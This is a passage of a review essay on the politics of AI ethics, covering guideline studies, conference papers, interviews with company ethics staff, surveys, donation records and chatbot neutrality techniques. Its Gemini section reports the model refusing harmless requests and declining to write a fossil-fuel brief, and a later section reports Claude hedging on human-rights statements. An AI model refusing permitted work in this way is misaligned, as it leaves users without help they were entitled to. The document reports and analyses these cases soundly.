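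The results also depend on who did the labelling. In a statement about themselves, Birhane and colleagues say they are challenging "the cloak of objectivity", and they list abolitionist community organising among their backgrounds. A team of free-market economists might have started with a list of values that included economic growth and consumer choice, and read the same praise of efficiency as concern for the public. Sandra Harding's warning that colleagues fail to notice the assumptions they share applies to the people labelling the papers as well as to their writers. Birhane and colleagues accept that others might label some sentences differently, and they have published all their labels so that anyone can check.

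### Agreement on principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that most of the 84 ethics guidelines they compared mention justice or fairness. They searched four online collections, the results of six Google queries, and the references in the documents they found, up to 23 April 2019. They accepted documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, which excluded guidelines that existed only in Chinese or Arabic. One researcher attached 3,457 labels to the texts, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted these under 11 headings.

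The headings make the documents look more alike than they are. "Justice and fairness" covers any document that mentions consistency, equality, inclusion, diversity, non-discrimination or a right to challenge decisions, among other things. A guideline that called for consistency would favour the first interview list and one that called for equality would favour the second, but both would count under this heading.

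Jobin and colleagues themselves report that the documents diverge on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom and what they apply to, and how to put them into practice. Companies wrote about discrimination much less than about fairness and unwanted bias. To make systems transparent, data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits, while companies mainly proposed technical solutions. Some documents recommended larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, which is hard to combine with giving people more control over their data. Only six documents mentioned solidarity, calling for measures such as a strong social safety net and a wider sharing of AI's benefits. Other authors may have avoided the subject because it was divisive or because they thought welfare policy had no place in a document about AI, and a count of mentions cannot show which.

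Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that agreement on ethical principles hides political conflict. He calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", the philosopher W. B. Gallie's term for ideas that people interpret differently because of their political and philosophical beliefs. A company that adopts a principle of fairness still has to turn it into a norm, such as "do not disadvantage any group", and then into a requirement, such as a limit on the gap between groups' interview rates. Each step needs its own justification. Agreeing on the principle does not settle the norm or the requirement, so developers end up interpreting the principle as they see fit.

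Medicine has vague principles too. Mittelstadt thinks they work better there because doctors share the aim of helping the patient, have a long professional history to draw on, have tested ways of turning principles into practice, and can lose their licence for misconduct. AI developers have little of this, and their companies' first duty is to shareholders. Mittelstadt relies on Jobin and colleagues' collection of guidelines, so the two works are not independent evidence that the principles are vague. He also grants that vagueness can be useful, since it lets people adapt a principle to a particular case. And rivals who could never agree on a definition of fairness may still agree to test for it. But on Mittelstadt's account, the people who wrote the guidelines have mostly avoided the contested questions, and someone else answers them later, often without saying so.

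A published code of ethics may not change what people decide. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 11 short ethical scenarios about software to 63 students and 105 professional developers. They also gave some participants the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, and told them to consider it. Those participants' answers did not differ detectably from the others'. A study of this size could miss a small effect, and people who already shared the code's values would have had no reason to change their answers. The study also tested what people said they would do in imaginary cases, not what they did at work. But Mittelstadt cites a wider review of research on professional codes, which found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, and that codes helped only where organisations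 enforced them and made them part of their culture.

### Papers from the ethics conferences

Other studies examine what AI ethics researchers themselves do, using FAccT and AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. Conferences on ethics and society produced only 2.5% of the 69,290 AI conference papers from 2020 to 2025 that *Whose Safety?* (2026) analyses.

*Four Years of FAccT* (2022) found that most FAccT papers on fairness deal with unequal outcomes between social groups. Few ask whether procedures are fair, or whether what people get is in proportion to what they contribute. Someone who prefers the first interview list could reasonably complain that the field's usual question favours the second, though a researcher can measure a gap without condemning it. On accountability, most papers propose auditing tools or industry standards with which companies would govern themselves, and hardly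 any deal with regulation. A critic of large technology companies could just as reasonably object to that. FAccT's choice of topics therefore leans in more than one political direction.

*The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) rates FAccT and AIES papers on how concretely they connect their topic to some form of oppression or marginalisation. It rates most as agnostic or weak, meaning that they mention harms only implicitly or not at all, and calls this inadequate. A supporter of the separation view could use the same ratings to praise the agnostic authors for their restraint. The ratings are evidence that many people in AI ethics do not take open positions on who suffers harm, but the raters had decided before they began that people in the field should take such positions.

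An agnostic paper may still contain an unstated position, and finding it takes close reading. Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, found that papers on fairness in machine learning carefully list the mathematical assumptions behind a proof but give much less attention to the moral ones. Cooper argues that when someone spells these out, the results are often unclear or contradictory. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) makes the same criticism of studies of how much accuracy a system must give up to be fair.

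In the hiring example, an author who reports that the second interview list is less accurate has assumed that managers rate people fairly. If managers underrated members of group B, the second list might be more accurate than the first. Cooper's method can show that some authors in leading venues leave such assumptions unstated, but not how many do.

Some unstated positions may come from habit. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of research on bias in AI, found that researchers tend to use narrow ideas of bias that centre on gender. An analysis cited in *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026) found that 84% of FAccT studies dealt only with Western populations. A team can test for gender bias among Americans without arguing that caste bias in India matters less, but if nearly every team makes similar choices, people who build AI systems will have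 good tests for gender bias and poor tests for caste bias.

For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 AI ethics papers from FAccT and AIES, from 2018 to July 2025, and 1,780 papers on AI safety, which deals with problems such as misuse, technical failure and loss of control. They drew up lists of risks and remedies, and one of them assigned each paper to up to three categories after reading its title and abstract. Topics that belonged mostly to AI ethics included injustice, the management of workers by algorithm, unequal effects of climate change, and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions. Most of these are political in the broad sense.

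Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score how far each paper engaged with the other field. It placed 95.4% of the papers in the category "disengagement". Only 32 confronted the other field outright, about 26 of them from AI ethics. This is weak evidence that researchers avoid controversy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions between the fields, but their scoring also counts papers whose writers had no reason to mention those tensions. For example, someone writing about appeals against benefit decisions need not discuss whether AI could escape human control.

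The checks on the model's scores were also limited. When the researchers scored a sample of papers themselves, their agreement with the model was modest, with kappas of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for how far a paper combined the two fields' ideas. The kappas rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores, but the human scores were then no longer independent of the model's.

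None of these categories measures partisanship. A conference can be full of papers about injustice without favouring a party, and counting words would not show whether it does. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) started with 241 FAccT and AIES articles that contained the word "trustworthiness" and kept only 43, partly because authors often use the term without making it their theme. A test for partisanship would have to compare each paper's recommendations with the proposals of rival parties. The coders would also need to come from more than one political camp, or the result would be open to the same objection as Birhane and colleagues' conclusion about power.

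### What people in company ethics teams report

Interviews can reveal what an author left out of a published paper or guideline to satisfy a manager, if people are willing to talk. In 2019 Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd published a study of "ethics owners", their term for employees who handle ethical problems inside technology companies. They described three beliefs that get in the way of this work: that talented people rise on merit and so can judge for themselves, that technology can solve social problems, and that markets should decide what companies do. The belief about markets is political in the broad sense, so politics is already present in the company when an ethics owner challenges it.

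Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, looked for more practical obstacles. They contacted over 150 people and interviewed 25. Most of the 25 worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and four worked in machine learning without that focus. Many of those who declined an interview cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of the people interviewed refused to be recorded.

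Their interviewees mostly found colleagues friendly to the idea of ethics, but described three barriers to acting on it. The most important was the product launch. Product managers controlled time and money, and teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when a serious objection would delay its release. The second barrier was that companies rewarded staff for revenue or numbers of users. One intern had to look for proof that a harmful feature would lose more money than restricting it would. The third was frequent reorganisation, which gave the same intern three bosses in three months. It broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on because few of them had the authority to order a change.

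People who raised concerns felt at risk. One man left the company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to have to blow the whistle if a problem surfaced near a launch, and he saw nothing to protect him. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, who were often the most committed to the work.

Ethics staff also had a reason to hide the moral content of their advice. One interviewee said she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams because she found them loaded. Instead, she offered to help make "a better product". This may well be good diplomacy, and it is sometimes accurate, since a voice assistant that misunderstands some accents is a worse product. But if she thinks a feature is unjust and objects only to its quality, her colleagues cannot argue with her real reason. A company that wants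 to keep politics out of ethics work may encourage staff to hide their reasons in this way, and end up with moral positions that nobody states.

On other questions, staff would gladly have let someone else decide. When they introduced engineers to tools for testing fairness, the engineers asked whether they needed to score 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer. Several interviewees wanted regulators to set standards so that individual employees would not have to make decisions that affect so many people. These members of ethics teams were asking for what the separation view recommends, which is to leave value choices to law.

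These interviews reach only people who are willing to talk, and the direction of the resulting bias is unclear. Employees who fear their company most may refuse, which would make the work look safer than it is, while those with a grievance may be keen to take part. Ali and colleagues also asked ten people outside the field, all product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is too small to generalise from, but the result fits the interviewees' accounts.

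Observation partly avoids the problem, because researchers also see people who would never volunteer for an interview about ethics. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes fieldwork at one technology organisation in 2023, where researchers sat in on 11 meetings of governance and project teams. They had planned to improve the organisation's checklists and templates for responsible AI, but found that resistance among the staff who were supposed to use them was a more pressing problem.

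Conditions may have improved since Ali and colleagues did their interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. It reports that awareness has grown and that the work has become more professional and routine, though people still lack training and support from their organisations. The evidence has clear limits. Researchers used interviews in 106 of the studies, with 27 people on average, and ran controlled experiments in only two. About 80% of the studies included Americans, and only nine included anyone from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, and all nine had written studies that qualified for the review. Such reviewers know the field well and have better access to companies than most outsiders, but they also have reason to think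 corporate ethics work is worth doing.

### Ethics washing and the power to decide

Critics often attribute weak ethics teams to ethics washing. Mittelstadt observes that a company can endorse vague principles without giving anything up, improve its reputation, and give lawmakers a reason not to regulate.

The interviews suggest that many ethics teams can impose little constraint, but are poor evidence of why companies set them up. Ali and colleagues did not mainly interview the executives who decide how much power an ethics team has, and few executives would admit to wanting a team for show. Ali and colleagues prefer an explanation from the sociology of organisations called decoupling, in which an organisation adopts a policy under outside pressure but daily work continues much as before because staff answer to other goals, even if nobody intends this. They also think the charge of ethics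 washing is too simple, because persuasive individuals do sometimes get products changed.

In one cited survey, 80% of people who audit algorithms had made recommendations that nobody carried out. That figure doesn't show how often recommendations are ignored, since it would include an auditor who had only one out of fifty rejected. A better test would be to record how often an ethics team recommends a costly change and how often the company makes it. Outsiders could seldom do this without the company's help.

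If ethics teams have little power, one argument for restraining their politics is much weaker. People who argue from legitimacy worry that unelected specialists settle public questions on a company's behalf. In most of the companies that Ali and colleagues describe, product managers settled these questions, for example by deciding whether there was time to test a system for fairness before launch. A manager who skips the test makes a value choice on behalf of the people the system will judge, perhaps without having any opinion about fairness. The worry applies better to the few companies where, according to interviewees, a committee had to approve any "sensitive use" of AI.

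## Surveys of whose values and politics shape AI ethics

The people who make value choices at an AI company, whether product managers or an ethics committee, make them on behalf of people outside it. Critics of AI ethics often assume that the decision-makers' values differ from the public's and that the difference follows political lines. Researchers have tested both assumptions with surveys, mostly in the United States.

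### Practitioners and the public before ChatGPT

*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compared three groups of Americans before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people. A survey company recruited 743 people to match the US census on gender, age, race, region and household income. Another 755 were crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling data for AI systems. The remaining 175 described themselves as AI practitioners. After the researchers dropped everyone who had failed more than one attention check, 516 members of the public, 607 crowdworkers and 140 practitioners remained.

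Participants picked the five most important values for AI systems from a list of 12. They also rated how much particular values mattered in a given setting, such as a bank's system for screening loan applicants, and chose between values that conflicted. In the representative sample, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often than this sample did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. The crowdworkers mostly agreed with the public.

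Fairness was a higher priority for practitioners only relative to the other values on the list. When they rated its importance in particular settings, they rated it slightly lower than the public did, and they gave most other values lower ratings too.

Politics explains part of the difference. Liberals were 10% more likely than conservatives to pick fairness among their five values, and 15.5% more likely to put it ahead of performance when the two conflicted. Among practitioners, 52% leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the representative sample, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about 27% of the difference in how the two groups evaluated fairness. But political leaning is a poor predictor of any one person's choice between fairness and performance, since the researchers' full statistical model, which also included the setting and other factors, explained only 8%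 of the variation in those choices.

The 175 practitioners may not have been typical, since 156 answered an open call on Twitter and the rest came from mailing lists at one large technology company. People who volunteer for a survey about responsible AI probably care more about the subject than their colleagues do. The definition of fairness was also broad. Participants read that a fair system "treats all people equally", works equally well for everyone and does not reinforce stereotypes. Supporters of either interview list in the hiring example could have picked fairness under that definition.

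### Where experts and the public differ

Other surveys differ on whether experts worry more than the public about bias. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) compares a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with a 2018 survey of a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The researchers rated bias in hiring as less important than the public did, and bias in criminal justice as slightly more important. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports 2024 surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts, in which 55% of each group were highly concerned about bias in decisions made by AI.

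The form of the question probably explains some of this. Practitioners who rate every problem lower than the public does can still rank bias above the other problems, as they did in the survey by Jakesch and colleagues. The samples also differ, and people who publish at technical conferences may not resemble people who answer a call on Twitter.

Gaps on some other subjects are much wider. Zhang and colleagues asked how much people would trust various organisations to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.73, while the public gave it 1.56. Researchers gave the United Nations 1.74, and the public gave it 1.06. In the survey by McClain and colleagues, 56% of experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, and 25% of experts and 56% of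 the public were greatly concerned about job losses.

Experts also disagree with one another. McClain and colleagues found that 63% of the men and 36% of the women among their experts expected AI to have a positive effect. Among the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private firms. These figures describe only the experts who replied, because nobody has reliable statistics on the whole profession to adjust them against. But they suggest that a company may get more sceptical advice if it recruits its ethics staff from universities than if it promotes its own engineers.

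One of the widest gaps between practitioners and the public concerns copyright. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, report that 31% of practitioners and 4% of the public thought companies should be allowed to train AI on public data without the copyright holders' consent, though 64% of practitioners opposed this. The 2025 survey covered only 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly Europeans, whom the researchers recruited through mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site.

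Such a gap does not show which group is right. Practitioners may know more about how hard it would be to trace and pay the owners of millions of documents, but they may also be defending their own interests. Loakman and Lin point out that faster development can raise practitioners' pay and advance their careers, while many other people fear being replaced by AI. A novelist answering the same question has an opposing interest. Even if everyone knew the same facts and had nothing to gain, they could still disagree about what companies owe authors.

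Researchers could partly separate these explanations by giving both groups the same information and asking again. If the gap closed, differences in knowledge would explain most of it. If it stayed open, values or interests would be the likelier cause, but the researchers still would not know whose values were better. Jakesch and colleagues warn that no "ought" follows from an "is". If most of the public approved of hiring only men, a reviewer's objection would be unrepresentative but not necessarily wrong.

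Representativeness matters more to the argument from legitimacy, which is about who may decide, not who is right. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that practitioners could follow their own judgement but would have to justify any choice that went against a widely held preference. This modest rule would respect both concerns.

### Which questions divide people by politics

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people with different politics object to the same algorithms. In one experiment, 598 US residents from an online panel read about an algorithm that recommends applicants for job interviews, and in another, 595 read about one that recommends defendants for release on bail.

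Each participant read one of four descriptions of an algorithm. The "fair" algorithm was equally likely to recommend similar people whatever their demographic group. The "affirmative" one favoured members of historically disadvantaged groups over others with similar qualifications or criminal records, and the "discriminatory" one favoured historically privileged groups in the same way. A control description did not mention groups. Participants never saw the labels "affirmative" and "discriminatory". They rated how fair and objective the algorithm was and how much they trusted and supported it.

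Liberals and conservatives gave the fair algorithm similar ratings. In hiring, more liberal participants trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm more and judged the discriminatory one more harshly, but these political differences were small. Lima and colleagues measured effects by partial eta-squared, roughly the share of variation in ratings that a factor explains after setting aside the other factors. It was between 0.14 and 0.19 for the type of algorithm, and only 0.02 or 0.03 for how political leaning changed reactions to each type.

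For bail, political leaning did not significantly change how people rated the different types, although the trend was similar. White participants gave the affirmative bail algorithm lower ratings than other participants did. Lima and colleagues suggest that people disagree about affirmative algorithms because they disagree about who is marginalised. Liberals, for example, were more likely to name racial minorities. Some participants first read two paragraphs on how hiring or bail decisions had long been unjust to certain groups, but this had no significant effect on their ratings.

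The affirmative algorithm in the hiring experiment only chose between similar candidates. The second interview list gives ten places to people with worse predicted ratings, so it might divide liberals and conservatives more sharply.

*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a March 2024 survey in which 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans rated how important four features were to them when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

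| Feature | Average, United States | Average, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias and treat groups fairly | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouraging positive social values through an aspirational view of society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Across the two countries, people on the left gave more weight than people on the right to reducing bias, and also to accuracy and safety. Since no party is against accuracy, part of the difference may be that people on the left want more of any safeguard. Supporters of the Democrats and of the German Greens rated all four features higher than other people did. On bias, the gap between Greens and other Germans was about 0.36 points wider than the gap between Democrats and other Americans. Women rated safety about half a point higher than men did,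 and bias reduction about a third of a point higher. People who strongly supported free speech cared slightly more about reducing bias, although one might expect them to oppose interference with AI output.

Questions about what government should do divide people more. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials in counties, towns and cities, 524 of them in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Each official rated five of 15 policies on whether they would benefit the country, from –2 to 2. The researchers estimated the effect of party after adjusting for other differences between the officials. They coded Democrats as 0, independents as 1 and Republicans as 2, so the estimated gap between Democrats and Republicans is twice the reported effect.

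| Policy | Officials in favour | Gap between Democrats and Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter data privacy rules | 80% | Not statistically significant |
| Retraining for people who may lose their jobs to automation | 76% | 0.6 points |
| Rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair | 72% | 0.6 points |
| Stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions | 55% | 0.8 points |
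| Bias audits of AI used in hiring | 52% | 0.8 points |
| Universal basic income | 24% | 1.7 points |

Democrats were more favourable than Republicans wherever the parties differed significantly. Yet both parties expected broadly similar effects from AI, so they disagreed more about remedies than about problems. They also moved closer on regulation in general between 2022 and 2023, as the share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Among the wider public, McClain and colleagues found that 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried more about too little regulation of AI than about too much.

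An ethics reviewer who recommends stronger privacy protection is therefore unlikely to please one party and annoy the other. The same is true of a reviewer who objects that a system treats equally qualified people differently because of their race, at least if the system favours a privileged group. A reviewer who wants a hiring system to favour disadvantaged applicants is taking a position more popular with liberals than with conservatives. Bias audits fall between these cases. A gap of 0.8 on a scale four points long is substantial, but many officials in each party probably still disagree with their party colleagues. The gap may have widened, because Hatz and colleagues did their surveys before the Trump administration began to dismantle disparate-impact rules in 2025.

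### The politics of AI researchers and company staff

Direct evidence on the politics of people who work in AI is scarce. The practitioners surveyed by Jakesch and colleagues leaned liberal more often than the public did, but they may not have been typical. There appears to be no survey of the political leanings of AI ethics researchers or of ethics staff at AI companies.

Researchers' views on AI policy are a poor guide to their politics. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and 825 US adults, about AI systems that might one day have feelings. Among the public, 66% wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, while the researchers were split, with 41% in favour and 40% against. This gap doesn't show that the researchers stood to the right of the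 public, even though Democratic officials are keener on AI regulation than Republican ones, because the researchers may just dislike rules that would restrict their own work.

Journalists have instead looked at political donations, because American filings list donors' employers. Pardes and Burke report in *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right* that 15% of donations by staff at Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta went to Republicans in the 2022 midterm cycle. For the 2026 midterms, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, lists $274,451 in donations from Google staff to candidates in the AI-related races it tracks. About 93% of that went to Democrats.

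Such totals can depend on very few people. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counts 302 donations from Anthropic employees to campaigns by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000. The average was over $12,500 per donor, so there were only about 70 donors. Transformer's *Anthropic* also includes gifts to political committees and counts $5.29 million, about 60% of it from six gifts to a single committee. The filings leave out employees who gave nothing and people who gave less than $200 in total. They also contain mistakes, such as listing a donor at OpenAI who had already left for Anthropic.

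Donors may also care more about one issue than about a party. Anthropic staff gave the most to the campaigns of Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, Democrats who had written state laws on AI safety in New York and California. A conservative who wanted strict AI laws might have given to them too. The committee that received the six large gifts, Public First, is bipartisan, so a gift to it does not reveal the donor's party. However, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First passed $3.3 million in one quarter to an affiliate that backs Democrats.

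An employer's name doesn't reliably indicate a person's politics either. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million to two political networks. One supports Donald Trump, and the other spent $6 million against Bores. Sixteen OpenAI employees gave Bores a total of $86,000. The company says employees who donate speak for themselves.

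Even a complete record of someone's donations would not show how they behave at work. A reviewer who gives to Democrats may apply the company's rules impartially, while one who has never donated may be harder on products whose customers she dislikes. To test whether politics affects reviewers' judgments, researchers could ask reviewers with different politics to assess the same hiring system, telling half that it disadvantages evangelical Christians and the other half that it disadvantages Muslims. If left-leaning reviewers objected more often to one version and right-leaning reviewers to the other, their politics would be influencing their verdicts in a way no general principle of fairness could justify.

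## Experiments and tests on whether AI systems can be politically neutral

Reviewers who suspect they are being tested may behave better than usual. Chatbots are easier to test, because researchers can send them thousands of requests from the left and from the right and compare the replies. Several developers have also tried hard to make their chatbots even-handed, so the results show how far AI developers can avoid taking political positions. An early attempt by Google to please everyone failed badly.

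### Gemini's pictures of people

In early February 2024 Google added an image generator to its chatbot, Gemini. Users soon found that when they asked for popes, knights, Nazis or America's Founding Fathers, nearly all the people in the pictures were non-white. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo quoted by Michigan Public (2024) that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias".

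Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google has users all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players may want to see a range of people. Google therefore tuned the feature to show a range, but failed to allow for requests where a range makes no sense. The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

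Many critics blamed the company's culture instead. In *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, former employees told Block and Reingold (2024) that Google put diversity ahead of making good products. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, called on Google to get rid of employees who used its power for a political programme and the managers who had let them, including Pichai.

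The two sides mostly agree about the mechanism. In *Google's Culture of Fear*, Solana relies on unnamed people close to the project, who said Gemini passed each image request to a smaller language model for rewriting. A request for a car mechanic might become several requests, one for an Asian mechanic and another for a black woman holding a wrench. The smaller model had learned this from examples that a third model wrote using Google's diversity rules. Raghavan also says Google meant to show a range of people. The two sides disagree about why nobody limited this to suitable requests.

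Solana's sources offer the most direct evidence for the cultural explanation. They said the team had been warned about the problem before launch, and one estimated that the team spent half its engineering hours on diversity. But the sources are anonymous, and Solana is openly hostile to Google's diversity policies. The main named witness in Block and Reingold's article, Shaun Maguire, left Google's investment arm in 2019, so he can describe the company's culture but not how it built Gemini. The investment arm called his claims about its hiring baseless.

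Thompson's evidence includes Gemini's written answers. Gemini would not write a brief in favour of fossil fuels, and it replied that it was hard to judge whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality rules had done more harm. These replies are better evidence of a political lean than the pictures are, because a fault in rewriting image requests cannot explain them. Google co-founder Sergey Brin accepted that Gemini leaned left in many cases, but said that the company had not intended this and did not fully understand it. A lean can come from the training data or from the people who rate a model's answers, even if no one in charge wants it.

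Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team before the company fired her, argued in TIME that Google had misapplied the lessons of AI ethics. In her view, ethics staff should begin by listing the ways people are likely to use a product, and any such list would have included requests for historical scenes. She guessed that the people best at this work had too little power at Google. Her guess fits what ethics staff at other companies have told interviewers, but she had her own dispute with Google. It also conflicts with Solana's report that the Responsible AI team championed the rewriting system.

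The published evidence shows that Google deliberately added diversity to the pictures, but not that political zeal stopped anyone from fixing the result. Solana's own sources also describe teams that rarely worked together and a company where nobody was in charge. Records of who gave warnings before the launch, and who overruled them, could settle much of this, but nobody has published them.

A more careful team would still have had to take a position, because a request for "a doctor" has no single correct answer, whereas the race of the Founding Fathers is a question of fact. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* explains that developers rewrite such requests partly because their training data lack diversity, so leaving the request alone would reproduce whatever is in the data. The pictures could instead match the doctors in the user's country, the doctors of the world,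 or the world's population. Each option is neutral relative to a different baseline, which is the difficulty Raz found in his example of the two warring states.

### Why complete neutrality is out of reach

Fisher and colleagues give several reasons why no developer can escape such choices. The ideal of neutrality favours some values, such as tolerance and civility, over others. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are political too. Saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can fully verify that a developer has achieved neutrality, since the effects of an answer are uncertain and the developer's intentions are hidden.

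Political neutrality is also difficult for technical reasons. People write the training data and rate the answers, and their opinions influence the model. Language models also generate words partly at random, so a model that is balanced on average may still give a particular user a slanted answer.

The technical problems are matters of degree, and better engineering may reduce them. The point about moderates is more basic, because a developer who trains a model to recommend the midpoint between two parties' tax plans is still training it to favor a particular tax policy. This objection applies to a model that gives opinions, but much less to one that explains both plans and recommends neither. Fisher and colleagues accept that some narrower kinds of neutrality may be possible for people who share values such as tolerance.

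### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Since Raz allows that neutrality can come in degrees, Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate it. The first four apply to a single answer, the next three to a whole system, and the last to all the AI systems that people can use.

| Technique | What happens | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users get no help, even if they need to know their rights |
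| Avoidance | The model gives a related fact but no answer | The reply may frustrate users or seem to endorse something |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out every reasonable view | Answers grow long, weak views may look as credible as strong ones, and someone has to define "reasonable" |
| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels its answer as slanted | The answer may still mislead or sway people |
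| Uniform neutrality | Everyone gets the same answer, and similar topics get similar treatment | Users lose answers suited to their situation, and the shared answer may be slanted |
| Reflective neutrality | The model matches each user's own politics | Users hear fewer opposing views, and tailoring takes more computing power and memory |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's general leanings | The leanings remain, and can influence even people who know about them |
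| Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings compete | Users may get contradictory or unsafe answers, and some groups cannot afford to build a model |

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which of the two interview lists a firm should use. Under reasonable pluralism, it would present the case for rewarding predicted performance and the case for equal chances. Under output transparency, it could recommend the second list and say that egalitarians tend to favour it. Under reflective neutrality, it would recommend the first list to some users and the second to others.

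Developers cannot combine all eight, because some conflict. Uniform neutrality means giving everyone the same answer, while reflective neutrality means giving each person an answer equally close to their own politics. To choose between these, a developer has to decide what it means to treat people alike, which is itself contested.

A model can also pass a technique's formal test and still be slanted. Uniform neutrality requires that M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L), meaning that the model gives roughly the same answer to question x whether it has background information K or L about the user. A chatbot that told everyone to vote for the same party would meet this condition. Neutrality through diversity requires the answers of different models to vary by more than some threshold, which could happen even if nine of ten models leaned the same way and the tenth was extreme.

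Fisher and colleagues then tested how models behaved in practice. On questions asking for a political opinion, GPT-4o gave several viewpoints 99.3% of the time. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21% of its answers, and Llama 3.3 did so in about 8%. GPT-4o also classified the answers. In a small check, its labels matched people's judgements only 75% of the time, so labelling errors may explain modest differences between models.

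The researchers had to choose which questions deserved a neutral answer. They wrote 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and decided that a model should simply endorse them. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views on 69% of them, the researchers treated this as excessive caution. Most people would want a chatbot to oppose slavery without hedging, but the Declaration also includes a right to medical care, and people disagree about whether governments owe this to everyone. A libertarian might find Claude's reply on that right more neutral than the one the researchers wanted.

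### Approval from both sides

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, first proposed leaving the judgement to people who disagree in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). He defines the best answer to a controversial question as the one that as many people as possible on each side approve of, with equal approval on both. He calls this standard maximum equal approval.

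Suppose 80% of one side and 40% of the other approve of answer A, while 62% and 60% approve of answer B. The first side prefers A and the second prefers B, so neither answer is better for both. The gap in approval is 40 points for A and 2 points for B, so Stray's standard selects B. If 50% of each side approve of a third answer, C, its gap is zero, but both sides prefer B, so C is eliminated before the gaps are compared. This step prevents developers from achieving balance by giving answers that both sides dislike equally.

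In the mathematical version, s₁(y) and s₂(y) are the two sides' approval of an answer y. The researcher first removes every answer that another one beats on one side without doing worse on the other. Those left form what economists call the Pareto frontier. From these, the researcher picks the answer that minimises

|s₁(y) − s₂(y)|.

Stray's standard gives the two sides equal weight, whatever their size. If 90% of the population belonged to the first side, 76% of people overall would approve of A and about 62% would approve of B, so A would win a simple vote. B would still win under Stray's standard. This protects minorities, but someone who thinks a larger group should have more influence could object, and nothing in the formula refutes that objection.

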